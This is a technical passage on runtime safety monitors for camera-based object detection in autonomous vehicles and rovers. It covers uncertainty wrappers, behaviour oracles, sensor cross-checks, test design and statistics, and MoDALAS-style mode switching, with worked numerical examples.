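An uncertainty wrapper treats the detector as a sealed box and estimates its error rate from the circumstances. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

1. The developer chooses factors that affect image quality, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and a way to measure each one.
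2. A decision tree divides labelled examples into groups with similar error rates. One group might be "heavy rain, after dark".
3. The developer measures the error rate of each group on new examples that represent the vehicle's intended use.
4. On the road, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching group and gives its error rate.

A separate check covers whether the vehicle is being used where its developers intended, for example by comparing its GPS position with permitted areas.

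The wrapper can also give an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the detector fails on 40 of 1,000 test examples in one group and on 2 of 50 in another. Both have a measured error rate of 4%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 5% for the first group and 12% for the second. The wrapper's estimates are therefore more conservative for conditions with little test data. Langford's behaviour categories do not account for sample size.

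Because the tree has sharp boundaries, its estimated error rate may change abruptly with a small change in conditions, such as between 14.9 and 15.1 metres if the tree divides pedestrians at a distance of 15 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested five alternatives on pedestrian detection with a YOLOv3 detector in the CARLA simulator, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. In one alternative, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres belonged half to one branch of the tree and half to the next. If those branches had error rates of 2% and 6%, the estimate would be 4%. All five alternatives gave smoother estimates, but they took more computing and were harder to interpret than a single tree. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising for accuracy.

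Distance is also hard for a wrapper to use in practice. A simulator supplies the distance to every pedestrian, but a vehicle cannot measure the distance to a person it has not detected. Developers should choose factors that the vehicle can measure even when the detector fails.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, apply this rule to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. They simulate taxiing at different times of day and in different weather, and record when the aircraft strays too far, for example by more than 2.5 metres over more than 10 time steps. They then train a monitor to predict these failures a few steps ahead. They suggest that the monitor could use the weather and the time of day instead of the camera images. A camera fault then could not mislead the monitor, whereas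 a behaviour oracle receives the same faulty images as the detector. However, the monitor also could not detect a raindrop on the lens.

### Weather and blockage classifiers

A weather classifier labels an image with a condition such as "fog" or "snow". A blockage classifier checks for mud, water or ice on the lens. A developer can train either one on human-labelled images without running the detector, and can use it with any number of detectors.

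Many classifiers assign a single label, but a wet street at night fits at least two categories. *Modeling Weather Uncertainty for Multi-weather Co-Presence Estimation* (2024) addresses this by estimating several conditions at once and allowing for uncertainty about each.

Even a perfect classifier doesn't measure how much a condition affects perception. In the runway experiment, the detector was right on 71% of the images with heavy artificial fog, so a system that rejected every foggy image would have discarded those correct results. The fog results of Mahin and colleagues also support this point. A developer therefore has to connect each label to measured performance, for example by using the classifier as an input to an uncertainty wrapper, as Gerber and colleagues suggest for a network that detects rain.

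A classifier alone is enough when the rule is about the weather itself. If the operational design domain forbids driving in snow, the vehicle has to recognise snow even if its detector still works well in it.

### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model could serve as a more flexible classifier. A developer could give it a camera image and ask whether anything is obscuring the road. It might describe smoke, a cracked lens or a plastic bag over the camera without special training, which would help with conditions that nobody listed in advance.

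The model's answer would describe the image, not how well the detector is working. The small models in Fauzan and Surya's experiment kept much of their accuracy until the fog was very thick. An object detector might fail in much thinner fog, and a model that could still recognise the car ahead might call the view adequate. As with any other monitor, a developer would have to compare the model's answers with the detector's measured recall. These models also usually take far longer per image than a small introspection network, so they suit slow changes such as gathering fog better than sudden glare.

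### Cross-checks against other sensors

A second sensor can show that the camera has missed a particular object. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) describes what each sensor measures and what limits it. A camera records light but does not measure distance directly. Lidar times the return of a laser pulse, so it works in the dark, but rain and fog weaken the pulse and scatter some of it back. Radar works better in poor visibility but locates objects less precisely and can pick up misleading reflections. Thermal cameras record heat, so they can show a person in darkness, but the contrast fades when the surroundings are about as warm as the person.

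A vehicle with a second sensor can estimate its camera's recall without hand-drawn boxes. Suppose lidar detects 50 pedestrians over several minutes of driving in daylight, and the camera also finds 30 of them. The camera's estimated recall is 30/50, or 60%. If it finds only 15 of the next 50 at dusk, the estimate falls to 30%. Each estimate has a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points, so the drop is much larger than chance would normally produce. The vehicle can't make this estimate on an empty road because there are no detections to compare.

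This estimate is accurate only if the two sensors miss different people. A small child far away may be hard for both to detect, and fog affects both. When both sensors miss the same person, the camera's recall looks better than it is. Lidar reflections that resemble a person make it look worse. Other sensors also cannot correct some camera failures. Iqbal and colleagues note that LED traffic lights flicker, so a camera with a short exposure can record a lit signal as dark. Radar and lidar cannot correct this because neither measures the colour of the light.

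The sensors also need precise alignment. According to the same survey, a one-degree error between camera and lidar shifts an object 100 metres away by 1.75 metres. The vehicle might then match a pedestrian in the image with the wrong lidar points, or report a disagreement even though both sensors are working.

Two sensors do not automatically provide a cross-check. When SMIRK's radar detects an object but its camera detects no pedestrian, SMIRK treats the object as something else and does not brake. A camera blinded by glare would disable the braking without raising an alarm. To use the disagreement as a warning, SMIRK would have to track how often the radar detects objects that the camera never identifies as anything.

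Vehicles can also use signs of degraded perception when they combine sensors. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) calculates uncertainty scores for detections and uses them when merging the sensors' results. The scores helped separate real objects from false detections in snow and when a sensor was blinded. This can make the combined result more reliable, but it does not by itself determine when the vehicle should slow down.

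### Choosing a monitor

A behaviour oracle is a good choice when a few conditions cause most of the problems, software can simulate them well and the detector seldom changes. Engineers can also use its estimate of the condition to understand why it raised an alarm. An out-of-distribution detector is better for hazards that nobody can list in advance. Because it may reject many good images, it should trigger a mild response, such as driving more slowly.

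Plain confidence is easy to collect and worth using as an input to another monitor. Introspection suits a developer who has access to the detector's internal features and many labelled bad-weather images, and who wants warnings about individual images. An uncertainty wrapper is easier to defend to a safety assessor because it gives an error rate with a stated upper limit and a short list of reasons. A weather classifier is enough to enforce a written weather limit. A vision-language model is worth testing as a way to describe unexpected conditions.

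If a vehicle already carries lidar or radar, checking the camera against that sensor should come first, because the sensor can show where a person the camera missed is standing. The other monitors can only warn that the camera may be missing people.

Combining monitors catches more failures but adds false alarms. If three monitors each raise a false alarm on 5% of good images, independently of one another, and any one of them can stop the vehicle, it will stop on about 14% of good images. Requiring alarms from at least two monitors would reduce this to less than 1%, but the vehicle would then not stop for a failure that only one monitor can detect. A developer who adds an out-of-distribution detector to catch unlisted hazards should therefore let it stop the vehicle on its own, since the other monitors may not detect those hazards.

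## Testing an oracle before relying on it

Langford tested Enlil's oracles almost entirely on simulated weather. The exceptions were two Waymo photographs with real raindrops on the lens, in which the oracle located the drop and predicted that it could disrupt detection. Langford presents them as a proof of concept and recommends Enlil only where the "reality gap", the difference between simulated and real conditions, is insignificant. An assessor deciding whether a vehicle may depend on an oracle has to measure that gap and test for failures that simulating one condition at a time would not reveal.

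### Real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured the gap for semantic segmentation, a related task in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. They tested many networks trained on ordinary street images on both artificially altered images and ACDC's real ones. If simulated fog were a good proxy for real fog, the networks that performed best in simulated fog would also perform best in real fog.

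| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 alterations | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.35 means performance in simulated fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation in networks' performance in real fog. Performance on images overlaid with pictures of frost was a better predictor. The result for night is less informative, because the standard brightness alteration makes images lighter, not darker.

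Even a high correlation would not be enough for an oracle, which has to identify the point at which a particular detector starts to fail. The correlation shows only that simulation ranks networks in roughly the right order. It would be just as high if every network failed in real snow at half the density at which it failed in simulation.

A developer also cannot judge a simulation by how convincing it looks. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear ACDC images and asked three vision-language models whether the results were realistic. The models accepted 26% of the images from the better of two conventional image-processing libraries. They accepted 62% of that library's fog images but only 16% of its night images. They accepted 95% of the images from the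 best generative model, though most of its rejected images had changes to the scene itself. Among the conventional effects, fog was the most convincing and snow was one of the least, yet Agnihotri and colleagues found that simulated snow predicted real performance well and simulated fog did not. The two studies used different software, so the contrast is only suggestive.

A simulated condition can also resemble the wrong real one. In *A-BDD* (2024), a classifier trained on real weather labelled 46% of images with light synthetic rain as fog and only about 10% as rain. An oracle is trained on synthetic images but used on real ones, so it could make the opposite mistake and classify real fog as light rain. The assessor should check the oracle's estimate of the condition as well as its category.

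The best test material is real images sorted by severity, with the detector's score for each level. *Worsening Perception* (2021) reports such scores for one detector, as mean average precision:

| Real condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Good weather | 0.793 |
| Very light droplets on the lens | 0.796 |
| Light droplets | 0.763 |
| Moderate droplets | 0.730 |
| Heavy droplets | 0.587 |
| Late afternoon | 0.639 |
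| Sunset | 0.273 |
| Dusk | 0.043 |
| Night | 0.010 |

The levels contain different scenes, so traffic may explain some of the smaller differences. An oracle for this detector should warn about heavy droplets but not very light ones. It should certainly warn at sunset, when the detector has already lost two-thirds of its score. An oracle trained on uniformly dimmed photographs might not warn until dusk, and would then fail the test. The test has to compare groups of images because an oracle's categories describe average performance in a condition.

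*ACDC* (2021) contains about ten times as many annotated images of fog, night and rain as any comparable dataset at the time. Matching clear images helped annotators label areas that the weather had obscured. But the images were recorded on roads, where the density of the fog was not controlled. For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues recorded a test vehicle with camera, radar and lidar, by day and night, in a facility with adjustable, reproducible rain and fog. An assessor needs road recordings to test the oracle in varied conditions, and facility recordings to find how heavy the rain or fog must be before the oracle gives a warning.

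A good result for one condition does not carry over to the next. Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (2024) used synthetic images to train detectors to spot people from drones. In *Filling the Gaps*, they note that the effect of moving from synthetic to real images varies between uses and remains hard to predict.

### Unlisted and combined conditions

An assessor can test the oracle on conditions that the developer did not know about in advance, such as smoke, snow, mud on the lens or a cracked lens, though no test can cover every condition the developer failed to list. The developer can run a simpler version of this test earlier by training an oracle on all but one of several conditions and testing it on the one left out. The oracle fails the test if it confidently predicts "successful detection" on images where the detector finds almost nobody. The developer would then need another monitor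 for such conditions, or a rule that keeps the vehicle out of them.

An oracle can miss degradation caused by combined conditions, even if the developer has listed each condition. Suppose that light rain and dim light each reduce the detector's recall by 4%. Under MoDALAS's thresholds, read as relative losses, separate oracles would both report "little impact". If the effects multiply, the detector keeps 0.96 × 0.96 = 92% of its recall, a loss of about 8%, which is "degraded". A third condition of the same severity would bring the loss to 11.5%, which is "compromised", but each oracle would still report "little impact".

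Real combinations may be worse than this because the conditions interact. On a rainy night, headlights light up the falling drops and reflect off the wet road, which doesn't happen in daytime rain or on a dry night. Rain also tends to put drops on the lens.

Five conditions (fog, flare, falling rain, drops on the lens and darkness) make ten pairs, and the assessor should start with those that commonly occur together. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) provides synthetic images of rain at night and snow at night, and compares its synthetic images with real weather images. Such comparisons measure how similar the images are, so the assessor would still have to run the detector on real recordings of the same pair.

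The written operating limits should also cover combinations of conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of an operational design domain, which Rüter and colleagues quote, allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. A rover might be allowed to work in fog if visibility is at least 50 metres by day or at least 100 metres at night. The tests should then include fog near both limits.

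### Failures that the oracle and detector share

A behaviour oracle receives the same image as the detector, so one fault can make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the safety consultancy Adelard, gives a similar input data stream as an example cause. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) shares this problem with Langford's design because it also takes the same inputs as the component it monitors.

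The invented figures below show how much a shared fault matters. Each of 1,000 test encounters has a pedestrian ahead and conditions bad enough that the oracle should warn. Low sun blinds the camera in 50 of them.

| | Encounters | Detector misses the pedestrian | Oracle gives no warning | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blinded | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Other bad conditions | 950 | 19 | 19 | 0.4 |
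| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 59 | 32.4 |

The detector and the oracle each fail in 5.9% of the 1,000 encounters, and both are expected to fail in about 32, leaving the vehicle driving towards a pedestrian at normal speed. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.35%, or between three and four encounters, about a ninth of the expected number. The product is too low even though the table treats the two failures as independent within each row (80% of 40 is 32). If the oracle were silent in exactly the encounters where the detector missed someone, the number would be 59, or 17 times the product. An assessor should therefore count joint failures on the same encounters and never multiply rates from separate tests.

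An oracle that uses the same image as the detector does not always fail when the detector does. A completely white picture is useless to the detector but should be easy for an oracle to recognise as abnormal. Faults that leave the picture looking normal are more dangerous. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same sharp image of an empty road, nothing in the image would trigger a warning from the oracle. The assessor can create such faults deliberately to test the oracle. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends a similar method for military systems under attack, in which testers make the model fail and then check that its monitor detects the failure.

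The usual remedy is to cross-check the camera against another sensor. Besides lidar, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes using a second camera, which would reveal a frozen image, but low sun could blind both cameras at once. Adelard's templates mention a photocell as a simple way to detect bad lighting. By the templates' calculation, five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, would reach 0.991 by majority vote. That figure holds only if the sensors' errors are independent. If heavy rain makes all five miss the same 5% of objects, the recall of the vote cannot exceed 0.95.

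### After the detector changes

Enlil's labels may be wrong for the next version of the detector. Suppose the old detector starts to fail at a fog density of 0.40. If retraining moves this point to 0.60, the old oracle will raise false alarms between 0.40 and 0.60. If the developer instead compresses the detector to run on a cheaper chip and it starts to fail at 0.30, the oracle will miss failures between 0.30 and 0.40.

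In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed that an update can make a vehicle more dangerous even if it improves the component being monitored. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions at successive stages. The same safety monitor was used with each version. It used lidar to detect obstacles and braked if a crash was imminent. They tested every version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without the monitor.

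| Average over four traffic levels | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Crashes per km, with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The fifth version drove better than the earlier one without the monitor, but crashed more often with the monitor on. In the lightest traffic, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. The network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were too hard for the monitor. Combining the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor and the monitor's earlier success rate would have given a prediction of 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the real figure.

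The car still drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their monitor also checked the car's movements against lidar, whereas an oracle checks images. But the same thing could happen to an oracle, because retraining a detector on fog could remove the fog failures that the oracle recognises and leave mostly failures that it misses. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the learned component and its monitor together after every change.

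For an oracle, that assessment can begin with Enlil's archive. The developer runs the new detector on the archived contexts and counts how many have changed category. If 15% have, an oracle that was perfect for the old detector is now at most 85% accurate on that archive. Even if few have changed, the developer still has to run the tests on real recordings, because the new detector may fail in conditions that the archive does not contain.

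The National Academies warn that even an update to a sensor's software can change the data the sensor produces. A new exposure setting on the camera could change both the oracle's measure of how dark an image is and how well the detector works on that image.

### The regress objection

If a neural network is too unreliable to trust without a monitor, a monitor that is also a neural network seems to need its own monitor, and so on without end. Adelard's templates avoid this by keeping machine learning out of the monitor. Adelard argues that a monitor needs more assurance than the component it checks, and that machine learning would make the monitor more complex and perhaps impossible to verify.

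The oracle's job is only partly easier than the detector's. A detector has to find every pedestrian in any pose, clothing or position, while a fog oracle estimates two numbers and chooses between three categories. The small classifier at the end of the oracle is easy to check. But the two numbers come from a deep network that has to work on any street, so its inputs are just as varied as the detector's.

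A second reply is that the developer can make the oracle's errors fall on the safe side by having it warn at a lower probability of failure. Taken to the extreme, this always works. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that warns on every input makes the system safe but useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that expose the trade-off:

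- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with an ideal system.
- Availability cost is how much useful operation the monitor's interventions take away.

An oracle that always warned would do well on the first two and as badly as possible on the third. Enlil's oracle for fog on KITTI already gave false alarms in nearly a quarter of harmless simulated cases, which leaves little room to make it more cautious. False alarms can also be dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues note that hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, a risk their simulation left out.

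A lower threshold also works only if the oracle gives failure a probability well above zero. In fog near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, it might give 0.3, which a threshold of 0.2 would catch. For smoke or a frozen image, it might give 0.001, and a threshold low enough to catch that would trigger a warning almost all the time. Lowering the threshold can therefore make the oracle err towards false alarms rather than missed failures, but only in conditions it has learned.

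The objection therefore holds if the oracle is the vehicle's only protection. It is weaker if simple checks cover the blind spots, such as a photocell for darkness or a few lines of code that detect a repeated image. Those checks do not need another learned monitor. For the oracle itself, Adelard's templates suggest arguing from reliability instead of correctness, which requires measuring how often the network is wrong, not proving that it is right in every case.

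### How many trials are enough

Suppose the requirement is that the oracle misses fewer than 1% of the occasions on which it should warn. If its true miss rate were exactly 1%, it would get through n independent trials without a miss with probability 0.99ⁿ. To reject that possibility with 95% confidence, the assessor needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The oracle therefore has to pass 299 trials without a miss. Dividing 3 by the miss-rate limit gives a quick approximation, in this case 300. For a limit of 0.1%, the number rises to about 3,000. If the assessor accepts one miss, a 1% limit takes 473 trials, but the assessor has to choose that plan before starting. If the developer retrains the oracle after a miss, the count restarts from zero.

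A camera taking 10 images a second produces 300 images in half a minute, but these are not 300 trials. They show the same fog on the same street through the same lens, so an oracle that is right about the first image will probably be right about the rest. A standard formula for the number of independent trials that m related images are worth is

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between the oracle's errors on any two images in the recording. With 300 images and r = 0.5, the recording is worth about two trials. Even with r = 0.1, it is worth only about ten. The safest rule is to count each encounter once. Terrosi and colleagues did this for crashes, with at most one per simulated drive.

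Encounters should also be on different days and roads, and each must be one in which the oracle should warn. If only one drive in 50 meets fog thick enough to compromise the detector, 299 trials will take about 15,000 drives. Testing in a fog facility is much quicker, but repeated runs there share the same nozzles, lighting and background, so they are not fully independent. Simulation can supply thousands of independent contexts, but the results support claims only about simulated fog.

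The 299 trials cover only one condition. Testing five conditions and their ten pairs to the same standard would take 15 × 299 = 4,485 trials. Few developers could run that many on real roads, which is a good reason to restrict where and when the vehicle operates.

### Using the results in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety, like the one published for SMIRK. Langford uses Goal Structuring Notation, which draws the argument as a diagram of goals (the claims), solutions (the evidence) and other elements such as assumptions. A short case for a fog oracle might read:

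| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When fog compromises the detector, the oracle fails to warn in fewer than 1% of encounters. |
| Evidence | The oracle warned in time in all 299 independent encounters with such fog, on different days and roads. |
| Assumption | The vehicle has the same detector, camera and camera software as in the trials. |
| Assumption | Fog where the vehicle works resembles fog in the trials. |

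The first assumption is the most likely to fail, because developers update detectors regularly. After an update, the 299 encounters are evidence about a detector that the vehicle no longer uses.

Software can check this assumption. In AC-ROS, a framework for robots that Langford developed with Cheng and others, the pieces of evidence in an assurance case are functions that the robot evaluates as it runs. One function checks whether a patrolling rover has visited each waypoint in the allowed time. A similar function could compare the installed detector and camera software with the versions used in the trials. If they differed, the claim would no longer be supported, and the vehicle should stop treating the lack of a warning from the oracle as a sign that conditions are safe.

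The second assumption is harder to check automatically. In Adelard's templates, a "defeater" is a reason to doubt part of an argument. Several of the listed defeaters apply to monitors, including too little independence from the sensor and a test environment that is not realistic enough. A developer can respond to a defeater by adding evidence or narrowing the claim. For example, if all 299 encounters took place in daylight, the claim should cover only daylight fog, and the vehicle should not rely on the oracle in fog at night.

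## Switching the vehicle to a safer mode

MoDALAS checks the oracle's predicted category against the rover's requirements and, when the rover no longer meets them, changes its settings. Langford built the prototype on a one-fifth-scale electric truck, 1.1 metres long, with stereo cameras, wheel-speed sensors, GPS and an optional lidar.

### From the camera to the wheels

The software follows a design called the MAPE-K loop, which Langford credits to Kephart and Chess. The letters stand for its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and the knowledge base they share. On the rover, each step consists of one or more small programs that run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, and exchange messages over named channels.

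Suppose a dust cloud drifts in front of the rover. The signal travels as follows:

1. The cameras send each image to both the object detector and the oracle.
2. The oracle predicts category 1, "degraded", and publishes it on a channel.
3. A monitoring program detects that the category has changed from 0 and records the new value in the knowledge base, which also holds readings such as wheel speed and battery drain.
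4. The change triggers the analysis program, which checks the recorded values against the rover's requirements. If the rover fails the check, the program selects a stored response, called a tactic.
5. The planning program translates the tactic into settings for this particular rover, such as a lower top speed.
6. The execution program applies those settings when the rover is in a state in which the change is safe.
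7. The rover's route planner calculates a slower path that keeps further from obstacles, and the motor and steering follow it.

The oracle processes every image, but the loop reacts only when the oracle's category changes. If the oracle crashes in clear air, the knowledge base will still hold category 0 when the rover enters the dust. The requirements that Langford prints for MoDALAS include checks that the route planner, the GPS and either the lidar or the camera are working, but none for the oracle. Anunnaki's requirements set minimum rates, apparently for sending messages, for two components but not for the oracle. A developer could add a rule that treats a missing prediction as category 2, "compromised".

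### Goal models and tactics

MoDALAS stores the rover's requirements in a goal model written in KAOS, a notation that arranges requirements as a tree. The top of the tree is a broad goal, such as navigating the site. Branches divide it into smaller goals until each one is specific enough to check. A utility function then takes recorded values, such as speed, and returns 1 if the rover meets the goal and 0 if it does not.

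An event that threatens a goal is an "obstacle" in KAOS, even if nothing is physically in the way. A developer can attach a resolving goal to each obstacle, which states what the rover must do when the event occurs. MoDALAS has two obstacles for the detector:

| Obstacle | Oracle's category | Resolving goal |
|---|---|---|
| Detector is degraded | 1 | Distance from objects at least 1.0, speed at most 0.2 |
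| Detector is compromised | 2 | Speed 0 |

Tactics specify how to reach the result set by the resolving goals. Each tactic has a precondition, a list of actions and a postcondition. For a degraded detector, the tactic is "Reconfigure to Cautious Mode", and its precondition is category 1. Its actions set the distance to 1.0 and the speed to 0.2, and its postcondition is that the rover keeps within those limits. If several tactics fit the situation, MoDALAS chooses the one with the highest priority. Developers can set the priorities by hand or adjust them according to how well each tactic has worked.

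In the general scheme Langford adopts, the loop pauses while a tactic runs and then compares the result with the postcondition. Changing two settings is quick, so the pause hardly matters here. But a tactic that drove the rover to the edge of the site might take a minute, and the loop could not respond to a worsening from category 1 to category 2 until the tactic finished. MoDALAS's planning step allows a tactic to be interrupted if a mechanical fault develops. A developer with long tactics should also allow interruption when the oracle's category gets worse.

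### Working through the published limits

Langford gives the limits without units, but names the settings of the rover's route planner, Timed Elastic Band. The ROS Wiki's *teb local planner* page gives top speed in metres per second and minimum distance from obstacles in metres. In cautious mode, the rover must therefore stay at least 1 metre from objects and move no faster than 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of walking pace.

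To decide whether the rover needs to change, MoDALAS turns the whole goal model into one logical expression and fills in the recorded values. The examples below show the result for invented readings, assuming everything else on the rover is working.

| Category | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Requirements met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | No: too close and too fast |
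| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No: must stop |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | Yes |

In the last row, the rover is already slow and far from everything when the dust arrives, so it meets the cautious limits and MoDALAS selects no tactic. The planner's top speed stays at its normal value. If the rover then speeds up to 0.3 metres per second, the loop responds only after the rover has broken the cautious limit. Lowering the planner's limits whenever the category rises would avoid this.

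The dissertation's normal limits, for category 0, let the rover drive faster and come closer when the detector has found a pedestrian than when it has not. If the detector has found one, the rover may come within 0.5 metres and travel at 0.4 metres per second. Otherwise, it must stay 0.8 metres away and travel at no more than 0.3 metres per second. This is odd, and Langford may have swapped the two cases by mistake. The text of the 2023 journal version also gives 0.8 as a distance limit, again without a unit, but does not tie it to either case.

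If the limits were swapped back, the rover would apply the looser limits meant for places without people whenever the detector missed a pedestrian. The simplest remedy is to use 0.8 metres and 0.3 metres per second in both cases. Cautious mode is unaffected because its limits are stricter than either pair.

The dissertation prints the expression without brackets, so a developer who copies it into code also needs to add them. Most programming languages evaluate AND before OR, so without brackets the whole expression would be true whenever the route planner, GPS and lidar are working and there is a three-dimensional map of nearby points, regardless of the oracle's category.

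### A distance setting does not guarantee a distance

"Distance" in the goal model could mean the rover's actual distance from the nearest object or the minimum distance set in its route planner. Langford's example readings include a distance of 3.0 and a speed of 0.1, which look like measurements, but the cautious-mode tactic changes the planner's minimum distance.

Suppose a worker is standing 0.7 metres from the rover when dust arrives. The tactic can change the setting to 1 metre at once, but the worker is still 0.7 metres away. MoDALAS will record a success if the postcondition checks the setting, but if it checks the measured distance, the tactic will fail until the rover or the worker moves away. Checking the measured distance is safer, but it depends on sensors that the dust may also affect.

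The planner can also violate its minimum distance setting. According to the ROS Wiki, it treats the minimum as a soft constraint, so it penalises paths that go too close instead of ruling them out. This makes the calculation faster. In a narrow gap between a wall and a skip, the rover might pass 0.8 metres from an object despite a setting of 1 metre. If 1 metre is a safety requirement, a separate check should stop the rover whenever it gets closer.

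### Waiting for a safe moment to change

A change of mode can itself be dangerous. Langford's example is halting a rover during a high-speed turn. The execution step therefore has to find a "quiescent" state, one in which the rover can change safely. Langford describes three ways to make the transition, which Zhang and Cheng had defined in earlier work:

- In a one-point adaptation, the system moves from the old behaviour to the new one in a single step. Lowering the top speed of a slow rover on a straight path could work this way.
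- In a guided adaptation, the system first restricts its old behaviour until it reaches a safe state. A fast rover in a bend could slow down and straighten its wheels before stopping.
- In an overlap adaptation, the new behaviour starts before the old one ends. A vehicle could run two detectors side by side until the second is producing results.

The prototype moves slowly enough to stop easily. The planner's default acceleration limit is 0.5 metres per second squared. If this limit also applies to braking, the rover needs 16 centimetres to stop from 0.4 metres per second and 4 centimetres from 0.2. However, the same truck has a top speed of 27 metres per second, and a sudden change at that speed would be much more dangerous. A developer who raises the speed limits therefore has to plan the transition as well as the final mode.

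### The dust cloud

Langford demonstrates MoDALAS in scenarios that describe how the prototype's software responds. COVID-19 restrictions prevented a full-scale physical experiment at the construction site. The scenarios show that a warning can lead to a change of mode, but Langford did not measure whether this reduces collisions. That would require comparing the same rover with and without MoDALAS, similar to the comparison Terrosi and colleagues made for their simulated car.

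In the first scenario, the rover is recording a building site's progress and the oracle predicts category 0. As the rover approaches a worker, a departing dump truck raises a cloud of dust, and the oracle's prediction changes to category 1. The rover is moving too fast and too close to objects for a degraded detector, so MoDALAS selects cautious mode, in which the rover slows down and keeps a greater distance.

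Slowing the vehicle from 0.4 to 0.2 metres per second doubles the number of images the detector gets of a person ahead. The extra images help most in drifting dust, where a person hidden in one image may be visible a few seconds later.

The wider distance helps only if the rover has located the objects. The prototype uses its stereo cameras and lidar to build a three-dimensional map of nearby points. A worker the detector misses may still appear in this map as an unlabelled object, which the planner can steer around. But dust can spoil the cameras' part of the map, and the lidar is optional. On a rover without lidar, the same dust could hide the worker from both the detector and the map.

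When the dust settles, the oracle goes back to category 0. The analysis program finds that the obstacle no longer applies, and the rover returns to its previous speed and distance settings. Langford's scenario has a single dust cloud that arrives and clears, so the rover changes mode only twice. In gusty conditions it might switch repeatedly.

### The lens flare

In the second scenario, the rover is driving around a parked vehicle when sunlight reflected from the windscreen blinds the rover's cameras. The oracle predicts category 2, and MoDALAS sets the rover's maximum speed to zero. When the sun moves or a cloud covers it, the oracle predicts category 0 again and the rover drives on.

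The planner limits reversing speed separately, to 0.2 metres per second by default. A tactic that changes only the forward limit may therefore leave the rover able to reverse, perhaps towards somebody behind it. The developer should set both limits to zero.

A larger problem is that stopping can keep the rover in the conditions that made it stop. A moving rover might pass through a reflection from a windscreen in a second or two, but a stationary one stays in it until the sun or the clouds move. A dust cloud usually drifts away, but a raindrop on the lens might stay until somebody wipes it off. The developer needs to give the rover a second tactic for when a stop lasts too long, such as calling a person or cleaning the lens.

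Sometimes the vehicle can improve its own view. *ROSA* (2025) describes software for an underwater robot that searches for a pipeline, switching between three altitudes as the water's visibility changes. A rover blinded by a reflection could turn its camera a few degrees if another sensor confirmed that it had room. MoDALAS's rule for category 2 requires only zero speed, so the rover could turn a movable camera but could not drive out of the glare.

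### Checks that allow some tolerance

A goal model can also cause unnecessary interventions. MoDALAS checks the rover's brakes by testing whether friction is 2 newtons and tyre pressure is 221 kilopascals. In one scenario, the friction reading is 1.9 newtons. This fails an exact check, so the rover might call a supervisor because of sensor noise.

Langford's solution is RELAX, a language for writing requirements that a system can partly satisfy. With a tolerance of 0.5 newtons, a reading of 2 newtons scores 1, a reading of 1.9 scores about 0.8, and a reading of 1.5 scores 0. The tyre pressure scores 0.95. When a goal needs both conditions, MoDALAS compares the lower score with a threshold. Here the lower score is about 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, so the rover carries on.

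The published pseudocode for the friction score compares the reading with the tolerance instead of the target, so it wrongly gives a full score to any reading of at least 0.5 newtons. The running software presumably differs, since it produced the correct score of about 0.8. If a developer copied the pseudocode, a rover with very poor grip could stay in normal mode.

RELAX is intended for requirements that the system can safely miss slightly and temporarily. The developer should not use it to loosen the speed limits that apply when detection is degraded, because those limits are the protection that the oracle is supposed to trigger.

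### Poor lighting and manual mode

Anunnaki uses the same kind of loop but runs each step as an independent service. The goal model and the tactics are in separate files, so a developer can change the vehicle's response without rebuilding the detector or the oracle. Langford's demonstration uses a smaller rover with a camera and an ultrasonic range finder.

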